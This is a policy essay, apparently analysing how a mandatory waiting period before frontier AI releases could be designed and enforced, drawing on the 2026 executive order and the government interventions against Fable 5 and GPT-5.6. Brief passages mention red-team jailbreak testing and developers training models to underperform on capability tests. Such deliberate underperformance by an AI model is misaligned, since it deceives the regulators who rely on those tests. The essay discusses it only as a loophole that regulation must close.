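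Export controls on chips would enlarge the gap G instead of equalising D. If they increased the gap from 180 to 270 days, the United States could adopt a 90-day wait and keep its 180-day lead. Amodei wants to pursue cooperation with China while "holding the line" on these controls, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs three bills to that end, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The controls have limits, since Trump has approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. They may also make an agreement harder to reach, unless the United States would relax them in return for a Chinese wait.

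Congress could also let an official suspend the wait if a foreign model caught up. This would address Trump's worry most directly, because the wait would end before the United States lost its lead. The suspension would have to apply to every covered developer at once to keep the delay equal. The official would also need a reliable measure of the foreign model's abilities. British and American testers produced a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills before Moonshot published the weights, so a quick judgment is possible, at least in one field. Developers who wanted to launch would have an incentive to cite a rival's most flattering benchmarks, and Moonshot's own figures in July would have let them do so.

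The harder problem is that a suspension would remove the required testing time when a close rival puts companies under the most pressure to cut their tests. A law could shorten the wait gradually, for example by limiting it to a third of the gap that CAISI last measured. With a gap of 180 days, American developers would wait 60 days and keep a lead of 120. If the gap fell to 90 days, they would wait 30 and keep 60. If a Chinese model came within two weeks of the frontier, the wait would be less than five days, which is too short for most tests that need people.

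## What happened when the United States asked for up to 30 days

The United States has already tried a voluntary pre-release window. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new frontier model. By the end of June, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to postpone a public launch. Neither intervention followed the order's procedure, and the two companies lost different amounts of time.

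### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April prompted the order. In *Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday*, Gold reported for CNN that by May one version of the order gave the government 90 days with a model before launch, while some AI companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the order but accepted that a 90-day window would disadvantage participating companies in a race, because they would launch later than those that didn't take part. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff, and cited a remark by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models to review at once if every developer used the full 90 days, and about two with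 a 30-day window.

Trump called off the signing on 21 May, roughly three hours before the ceremony. Sacks had phoned him that morning, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump publicly cited the American lead over China, but Sacks had also warned him that a voluntary scheme might someday become mandatory, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the leaked draft.

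White House chief of staff Susie Wiles revived the order with Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration it could not put off a decision forever. Trump agreed once he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days. The 30-day limit therefore reflects what companies would tolerate, which may be quite different from the time needed to test a model.

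Sacks won both the shorter window and a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But the leaked May draft was already voluntary, and its clause ruling out a licensing requirement is identical to the one in the order Trump signed. The lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences between the texts: the signed order cut the window from 90 days to 30 and formally included the Secretary of Commerce among the officials consulted.

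### What section 3 allows

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to design within 60 days a framework under which developers could let the government use a model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". Fenwick therefore describes the timing correctly, while O'Brien and WIRED wrongly place the 30 days before public release.

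The order sets no length for the phase when only a developer's partners have the model, so, as Fenwick points out, the public launch can be delayed by more than 30 days. If a developer hands over a model on 1 July and allows the full 30 days, its partners receive it on 31 July. If they then have exclusive access for three weeks, the public gets it on 21 August, 51 days after the handover. Under the May draft, the partners might have waited until 29 September.

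The period can also be much shorter than 30 days, because that is the maximum for the government's access, not a minimum wait for the company. The company can also decline to take part. The order doesn't provide for an extension if officials find a serious flaw on day 29, and it doesn't require the company to fix it.

The window might even reduce the time that other testers get. The order doesn't define "trusted partners", but if the term includes independent evaluators, a company that follows the order would have to keep them out until the government had finished. Axios reported that before the cancelled signing, a technology industry source had asked a similar question about allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests.

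Coverage depends on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons would not be covered. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, but they can't work this out from a published rule.

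The order's best-known clause, section 3(c), states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from using section 3 to impose such requirements, but it does not ban them altogether, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also says that companies cannot enforce the order in court. A company that had given the government the full 30 days could therefore still face an intervention under another law. Anthropic faced such an intervention ten days after Trump signed the order.

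### Eighteen days for Anthropic, thirteen for OpenAI

On 12 June at 5:21 pm, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

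Fable 5 had already undergone something close to the order's review. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic, the US government, the British AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. The directive's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a much narrower jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic maintained that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak.

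Giving the government early access did not guarantee that Anthropic could keep its model on the market. If the company is right, officials withdrew a popular model over a kind of weakness it had openly predicted at launch; otherwise, weeks of testing with the government failed to reveal a serious danger.

The administration restored access after weeks of negotiation, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted.

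OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first pre-emptive request of its kind to an American AI company. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied and gave around 20 companies a limited preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a memo described by Quartz (2026), Altman told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time.

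OpenAI publicly objected to this process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The company released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days later than planned. The delay was one day shorter than the 14 days some companies had asked for in May, but it came at a different stage. Under the order, the government's time comes before partners get the model, whereas OpenAI's partners used GPT-5.6 throughout the delay.

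| Window or delay | Length | What happened during it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May draft | Up to 90 days | Government access before trusted partners | Voluntary |
| Some companies' preference | For example, 14 days | Government review before launch | Voluntary |
| Signed order | Up to 30 days | Government access before trusted partners | Voluntary |
| Fable 5 | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June | Withdrawal from all customers after launch | Binding |
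| GPT-5.6 | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July | Partner access before public launch | Requested by officials |

OpenAI seems to have spent some of the 13 days improving the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. He didn't specify the changes, and he had good reason to be polite about officials whose cooperation he would need again. Even if he was right, the case supports approval more than a fixed wait, because OpenAI could hope to launch sooner by satisfying officials, which a fixed wait would not have allowed.

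Both interventions came before agencies had finished the framework the order required, so they show how officials behaved without settled rules, not how well a 30-day review works. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that cancelling the order would leave companies with terms set case by case. Trump then signed it, but companies still had no agreed terms for the next two months.

### What the uneven delays did to the race

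The June delays cut Anthropic's head start over GPT-5.6 from 17 days to about 12, whereas an equal wait is supposed to preserve the order of launches and the time between them. Without any intervention, Fable 5 would have been on the public market from 9 June, and GPT-5.6 would have arrived on 26 June. In practice, Fable 5 was available for three days before the directive and nine after 30 June, assuming that customers regained access that day.

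Anthropic would have lost more if officials had restrained only Anthropic. OpenAI would have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and would have had the market for the most capable models largely to itself for four days. By delaying GPT-5.6, officials gave Anthropic back some of its lead. Nobody appears to have intended this, and it depended on how long two separate negotiations lasted. If Anthropic's negotiations had lasted until 14 July, OpenAI would have launched five days before Fable 5 returned. A rule that delayed both launches by 13 days would have put Fable 5 on sale on 22 June and GPT-5.6 on 9 July, preserving Anthropic's 17-day lead.

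The two kinds of delay also affected customers differently. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a model they had never had, although a few early testers complained about losing access. Anthropic had to withdraw a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom had presumably started to build on it. A business choosing a supplier might well remember the withdrawal longer than the late launch.

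Other developers kept releasing models. Meta and SpaceXAI, which were trying to catch up with the leaders, both released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 launched. If officials intervene only in models with "Mythos-like" capability, a company just below that level can catch up without being delayed itself. A mandatory wait with a capability threshold would give companies just below it the same advantage, but companies would at least know the threshold in advance.

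Officials also took more control over who could use a model before its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own partners through the cybersecurity programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In mid-July the administration launched its own programme, Gold Eagle, to find and fix software flaws. People familiar with the plans told CNBC that companies would now need explicit government approval for each partner. The order provides only for developers to "collaborate" with the government in choosing partners.

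### A framework that few companies have read

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Only participating companies would get the details, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

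Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, although the order's test was cyber capability and its text doesn't exempt them. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might add open-weight models later.

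During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and limit their own employees' access. If the reports are accurate, the framework therefore includes a form of internal waiting period, which is not in the order. This could reduce the danger that METR and Amodei see in internal use, but probably not by much, because officials also asked for models as close to public release as possible, when employees have often been using them for weeks. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to the government 30 days before its partners received it, it would have done so on 8 March, 12 days after staff began using the model.

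Asking for nearly finished models lets officials test something very close to what the public will get, but it leaves developers less time to fix flaws. A developer that plans to launch on day 30 and learns of a flaw on day 25 has to either delay the launch or release the model with a known weakness. Because the framework is voluntary, it does not require the developer to delay.

Smaller developers complained that they didn't know the rules. Some weren't invited to the briefing, and people in the industry told Semafor that such companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a prediction that the exemption for open models could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles before release. Another prediction was that customers might come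 to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that work with open weights were also unsure whether they could submit their models at all.

Both effects are plausible and could occur together. A developer of open models might launch a month earlier than its closed competitor and still lose a contract with a bank that wanted a reviewed model. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy itself helps large companies because they are the ones that have read the rules. By September a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the rules to be published.

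The administration's defenders cited national security and the document's changing nature. Chilson partly agreed, telling Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the scheme works. This distinction matters for any rule that depends on equal treatment. Developers could accept a secret test of hacking ability, since publishing the questions would help companies train their models to pass or deliberately fail. But a company that agrees to wait 30 days needs to know that its rival is waiting too. If neither can see which models are covered or when each review began, each may suspect that the other has better terms, and both will again be under pressure to launch early.

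The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic uncertainties about it, including which models it covers and whether developers may share them with other governments. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for checking whether officials were treating companies alike.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the administration was already running a licensing system in practice. He conceded that no single step created one, but thought the steps together did, because officials now set the standard, decide who gets early access and determine when the public can have a model. On this view, the directive against Anthropic threatens every later developer, and OpenAI's agreement two weeks later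 was voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The White House rejects this description. When Axios reported on 8 July that OpenAI had permission to launch, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the GPT-5.6 restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also called its restraint voluntary. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation.

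The official's statement is wrong about Anthropic, because a binding directive determined when customers could use Fable 5. OpenAI's case is less clear. The June order gave officials no power to stop the launch. But Altman described the limited preview as "bad news", and a source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI never tried to launch over an objection, so nobody knows whether officials would have used their other powers to prevent it.

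A proper licensing law would at least include published criteria and a way to appeal, and many critics of the episode want Congress to pass something like it. Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic, in its statement disputing the directive, supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented Congress with a more basic choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring testing before release. It warned that the order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

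Conner also fears that a president could play favourites by holding back one company's model while letting a competitor launch, or by giving early access to one political party and not the other. A fixed wait would make it much harder to favour one company's launch, because every covered model could launch after the same number of days. It would not prevent favouritism in early access, because someone would still have to decide who may use a model before the public does. Early access would also be more valuable during a 60-day wait than it was during OpenAI's 13 days. If a law fixed the length of the wait but let officials choose the partners in secret, it could treat developers equally while giving some of their customers a two-month advantage over others.

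## How a waiting period could be enforced

Officials restrained Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 without a published rule. A statute would have to specify in advance which models must wait, when the waiting period starts and what happens to a company that launches too soon. Launch dates would be easy to enforce because public launches are visible to everyone. Companies would try to avoid or shorten the wait in other ways, for instance by keeping a model just below the threshold for coverage or starting the waiting period before the model was finished.

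### Which companies and models must wait

The simplest threshold to specify is the amount of computing power used in training. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, according to figures it published that December (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Under a waiting period with SB 53's threshold, Anthropic could therefore have launched most of its 2026 models on the day it finished them.

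The threshold might still have covered the largest models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods introduced later in 2026 get roughly three times as much out of each operation. If both guesses are right, a developer using those methods could now match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations. Another improvement of the same size would reduce the operations needed to a third of the threshold.

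Congress could choose a lower threshold, but as training gets cheaper, a low threshold covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also show how hard the operations are to count. They ask, for example, whether the total should include the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier point. If synthetic data is left out, a developer could use 0.6 × 10^26 operations to train a model it never releases, have that model write training data, and then use 0.5 × 10^26 operations to train a second model on that data. Each model would be below the threshold, though together they exceed it. SB 53 already adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, and a waiting-period law could also add the operations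 used to train any model that supplied the training data, but every such addition gives lawyers something new to dispute.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A rule based on loss would have treated three successive versions of Claude Sonnet as the same model. Radar Digital reports that they had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests.

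Tests of the finished model avoid this problem, but a developer could train its model to do badly on them, or test it without its best tools. Outside testers could reduce the risk by running the model in its strongest configuration. annawang would also penalise a developer that declared a model exempt and later found that the rule covered it, which would give developers who are unsure some reason to wait.

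Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. They suggest covering any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing power, and count only five to ten such companies in the United States. Accountants already audit this spending, and a company can't easily hide billions of dollars, though it could split the spending among subsidiaries unless the law counted their totals together. A spending threshold would also cover a new company that spends $150 million a month before it has any revenue, whereas SB 53's heavier duties would not apply to it because they require more than $500 million in annual revenue.

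A spending threshold doesn't take the individual model into account. A large company would have to wait before releasing a small model for sorting customer emails, while a frugal developer that had distilled a frontier model would not. The two thresholds work better together. Spending could decide which companies must file, and each of their models would then have to wait unless the company showed that the model was not a major advance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that the EU can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk directly, and the law could adopt a similar power to cover the frugal developer.

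### One upgrade in ten pieces

A developer could avoid a waiting period that applies only to large improvements by splitting an upgrade into small releases. Suppose the law imposes a 60-day wait on any model that scores at least five points more than the developer's previous release on the official capability test. A developer's current model, which has been through a waiting period, scores 100, and its finished upgrade scores 120. The developer could divide the upgrade into ten versions, each two points better than the last, and release one every three days. The tenth would go on sale 27 days after the first, without any of them having to wait.

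Congress could close this gap by borrowing annawang's rule for internal use, which compares each version with the last model that completed its wait. The versions that score 102 and 104 could still go on sale immediately, but the third would have to wait because its score of 106 is six points above the baseline. The developer would do best to start the waiting period for the whole upgrade on day 0 and launch it on day 60. Splitting the upgrade would get only four of the twenty points to customers early, which a legislator could probably tolerate.

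The baseline for deciding whether a new model must wait has to be the developer's own previous model. Suppose the wait is 60 days, developer A finishes a 120-point model on day 0, and developer B finishes an equal one on day 20. A launches on day 60. If the baseline were the best model on the market, B could launch that day too, because its model would no longer be better than the best one available, and A would lose its 20-day lead. With B's own previous model as the baseline, B launches on day 80.

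A developer can also improve its product without changing the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the same model does better on many tasks when it has longer to think, and that much of an AI system's ability now comes from the software around the model. A company could raise its score from 100 to 110 this way while the model's weights, and therefore its hash, stayed the same. The test would have to cover the product as customers use it, with its tools and at the longest thinking time they can buy. Raising that limit would then count as an update.

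### Starting the clock

Gould and Bostock count Amodei's proposed wait from the end of training, which the company itself would have to declare. Under a 45-day rule, a company could declare training over on 1 March, keep improving the model until 5 April, and release it on 15 April, ten days after it was actually finished.

A sworn filing would make it riskier to misreport when training ended, because an executive would have to sign a statement giving the date and could be prosecuted for lying. But an honest executive might still disagree with the agency about what "ended" means when engineers keep making small adjustments. The filing is much more useful if it includes a hash of the finished version, as annawang suggests, because any later change to the weights would produce a different hash.

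Handing a fixed version to an outside evaluator also helps because someone other than the company records the date and the evaluator has the model for the whole wait. The weights could stay on the developer's own servers, which would lower the risk of theft. A busy evaluator might lengthen the wait by refusing delivery, so the statute should start the waiting period when the developer offers working access, even if no one is ready to test.

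Both methods depend on the developer selling the version it filed. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) observes that outsiders cannot confirm that the model in a safety report is the one they are using. Tang contrasts this with commercial operating systems, where each component has a hash that outsiders can check. For an AI model that runs on the developer's servers, an auditor would have to inspect the servers at launch and at random times afterward, and compare the file in use with the one on record.

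The harder choice is whether changes to the model during the wait should restart the clock. If testers find a flaw on day 40 of a 60-day wait and the repair takes ten days, restarting the clock after every change would delay the launch from day 60 to day 110. The company would then have a strong incentive to leave the flaw unfixed. But if changes never restarted the clock, a company could file a mediocre model on day 0 and replace it with a far better one on day 59.

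A law could distinguish the two cases by measuring the model's capability again. A change that made the model markedly more capable would start a new 60-day wait, while any other change to the weights would require only 14 days of further tests. The repaired model could then launch on day 64. Changes to separate filters don't alter the weights, so they need not lengthen the wait, although testers should check that the new filters work.

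### Previews and urgent repairs

If any outside access counted as release, the evaluators who are supposed to test the model couldn't use it, so every version of the rule needs to exempt them. It is less clear whether other partners should be exempt. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to receive models first, but a company could use such an exemption to launch early by calling its customers partners.

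Limiting the number of partners would not prevent this. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 preview to around 20 companies, and even a list that short could include the owner of an app with 50 million users. A limit on the number of people with access, say 5,000 named users, would be harder to evade. The law could also restrict partners to testing and repairing software, forbid them to build products on the model, and require the developer to file the list of partners with the agency.

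Partners should also use the model on the developer's servers and never hold its weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

Urgent repairs need their own exemption. If attackers found a jailbreak in a model already on sale, a 60-day wait would leave every user exposed even after a repaired version was ready. But a developer could abuse the exemption by including an upgrade in the repair. The exemption could therefore cover only models already on the market, let the developer release the repair immediately, and require it to submit the new version for a capability test within a week. If the score had risen by more than the test's margin of error, the developer would have to withdraw the version and put it through the normal wait. If only a new, more capable model could stop an emergency, Congress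 could adapt annawang's early release of a single named version.

### Catching a breach

Investigators enforcing a wait before launch would mainly look for false start dates and changed models. A large training run leaves evidence of both. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips 100 days. Records from the company that supplies the chips or the data centre would show when a job of that size ended, and could expose a developer that had claimed an earlier date.

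These records are limited because the final stages of training may use far fewer chips, and because a developer with its own data centres keeps the records itself. backslashN points out that models that need less computing power are also harder to find by monitoring chips. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties on both developers and suppliers of computing power. CSIS notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers.

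Employees are likely to know more than any outside record shows. Most of the frontier AI rules that CSIS compares protect whistleblowers, though the RAISE Act does not. A waiting-period law could also pay them. In large cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. At those rates, the minimum reward on a $1.2 billion fine would be $120 million, which should make a conspiracy to falsify a date very hard to keep secret.

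A waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own research is much harder to enforce. The public can't see when an employee asks the model for a better training method, but evaluators inside the company could look for such use in its logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan for embedded evaluators to monitor, among other things, how much of its AI research its models perform and how it divides its computing power.

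The first results show that giving evaluators access does not by itself inform the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company reasonably wanted to protect information that could help other developers, but a regulator can't bring a case on evidence it has never seen. Khan raises a similar problem with OpenAI's proposed transparency reports and suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator.

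OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. Sexton warns that auditors paid by the laboratories could approve models without real scrutiny. An agency could reduce that risk by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all covered developers.

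### Powers in existing laws

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, but none of their laws appears to let an official postpone a launch. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model. A company that hasn't finished its report must therefore delay the launch, but only until it publishes the report.

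State legislators have tended to give up the powers that would be most useful for enforcing a wait. California and New York considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea, though Illinois does require them. CSIS notes that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave out the duty to be able to shut a model down completely, which was one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions. New York does require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

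Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The Commission could use these powers to delay a particular model in Europe, but they don't require all developers to wait the same length of time, so a European waiting period would need new legislation.

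A federal power to block individual models could support a waiting period by letting officials remove a model that a developer had launched too soon. Two recent drafts would create such a power. A Senate draft of September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft bill would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency that could stop a model, and would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

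### When a fine is cheaper than waiting

A company that launches 60 days early and earns an extra $20 million a day would gain $1.2 billion. SB 53 allows a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which the company would earn back in 72 minutes. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties may be large enough to make companies file their reports, but a waiting period would need much larger ones.

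A fine on the European scale, 3% of annual revenue, comes closer to deterring an early release. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in August 2026, that is $1.95 billion. This is more than the gain from releasing early, but the company will also consider its chance of not being punished.

| Chance of paying the fine | Average cost of a $1.95 billion fine | Gain from launching 60 days early | Cheaper choice |
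|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.95 billion | $1.2 billion | Wait |
| 75% | $1.46 billion | $1.2 billion | Wait |
| 50% | $0.98 billion | $1.2 billion | Launch early |
| 25% | $0.49 billion | $1.2 billion | Launch early |

The fine stops being a deterrent when the chance of paying it falls below about 62%. An open breach, such as a launch on day 10 of a 60-day wait, would almost certainly lead to a case, but a lie about when the wait began might not. If investigators caught only a quarter of such lies, the fine would have to exceed $4.8 billion to deter them. Launching early may also be worth more than the extra revenue, since a company that gets ahead of a rival can keep some of the customers it gains.

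Fines based on turnover could also be too low for the newcomer with no revenue, which would face a maximum of €15 million under the European formula. If an early launch brought it $2 million a day, it would gain $120 million in 60 days, several times the fine. A fixed fine for each day of early sales would avoid this, provided the company could pay.

An injunction, a court order to stop, would reduce what a company gains by releasing a model early. If a court made the large company withdraw its model after five days, the company would have earned $100 million instead of $1.2 billion, so a much smaller fine would be enough to deter it. But customers who had started to rely on the model would suffer, as Fable 5's users did in June, and rivals would have had five days to distil it.

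A temporary market ban could be the most practical penalty. The law could bar the model from sale for two days for every day it was on sale too early, so a company that gained 60 days would lose 120. Nobody would have to calculate the profit from the early release, because a company would lose more from a ban on a more valuable model. The ban would also hurt a newcomer without revenue. It might not deter a company that expected a rival's launch to make its model obsolete, so the ban should also apply to the developer's next model if the first is no longer worth selling.

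### Weights that nobody can recall

Remedies that stop sales don't work once a developer has published a model's weights. A court can order the developer to take down the file, but copies remain on private computers. The public loses the whole benefit of the waiting period before the court can act.

The law has to rely on deterrence. A developer that planned to publish weights could post a bond at the start of the waiting period and get the money back at the end. This would help deter companies too poor to pay a fine afterwards, but it would also make open publication harder for small developers. Personal penalties for the executives who signed the filing would not affect honest companies, but they would do little to deter developers abroad, beyond the reach of American courts.

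A developer might also let its weights leak and deny responsibility. Congress could make the developer liable for any leak during the waiting period unless it had met a set security standard. This would also encourage precautions against real theft. The standard would need to be achievable, because otherwise the rule would be harsh on a company that had done everything reasonable and still lost its model to a foreign intelligence service.

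### Congress and the First Amendment

A uniform waiting period would very likely need a new statute. Executive Order 14409 created only a voluntary scheme, so it cannot be used to make waiting compulsory. The government used export controls against Fable 5, but those controls restrict access by foreigners, so a company that could reliably check its users' nationality could keep selling to Americans. The Supreme Court also held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear permission from Congress before they decide questions of great economic importance.

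Congress should write as many of the terms as possible into that statute. Khan points out that to revise binding rules, an agency must normally publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons. Several generations of models could appear in the meantime. A formula avoids some of this delay. For example, if the law covered any model within ten points of the best one on the market, the threshold would rise automatically as models improved.

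A developer could still challenge the statute as a prior restraint, a rule that prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. The challenge would depend partly on whether an AI model's output is speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects this output, in part because people have a right to read what models write and to use models to express themselves. Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answers are not its developer's speech, because the developer does not choose what any particular answer will say.

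Even if Volokh and his colleagues are right, a court might treat the wait as a rule about what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function. This reasoning fits a wait for models that can break into computer networks well, but it would not fit a wait that Congress justified by the persuasive power of a model's political arguments.

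A fixed wait has a legal advantage over an approval requirement because no official decides which models the public may have. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that licensing systems in which officials make such choices must provide quick decisions and prompt access to a court. But courts can still strike down a neutral waiting period. In 2005 a federal appeals court struck down a Dearborn, Michigan, rule that required 30 days' notice for marches. The rule applied to every group, but the court found the period longer than the city needed.

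The government would therefore have to show why 60 days are necessary rather than 20, and there is little public evidence on how long testing takes. A wait would be easier to defend if the law required particular tests during it, because the time needed for those tests would justify its length. A narrow threshold would also make the wait easier to defend. Amodei's wait before research use should face the weakest challenge, because it doesn't keep the model or its answers from the public.

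The free speech question is hardest for open weights, since publishing them looks more like publishing a book than selling a service does. A federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read billions of numerical weights that way. Rozenshtein has argued on similar grounds that there is no general right to distribute them. If courts disagreed, the government would have the least power to delay the release of open weights, even though it can do nothing once they are published.

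### What CAISI would still have to do

At the rate Chilson described in May, six releases in three months, CAISI would see about 24 models a year. If it spent its whole budget of about $15 million on them, it would have about $625,000 for each. OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on human evaluators alone for one set of tests on GPT-4o. The $100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI would allow about $4.2 million per model.

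A fixed wait would make some of this work unnecessary, because the model could launch on the set date even if CAISI had not tested it.

| Task | Approval rule | Fixed wait |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which developers and models the law covers | Yes | Yes |
| Record start dates and check hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge whether an update is a major advance | Yes | Yes |
| Check partner lists and urgent repairs | Yes | Yes |
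| Investigate suspected breaches | Yes | Yes |
| Set a standard for acceptable risk | Yes | No |
| Finish a full safety evaluation before each launch | Yes | No |
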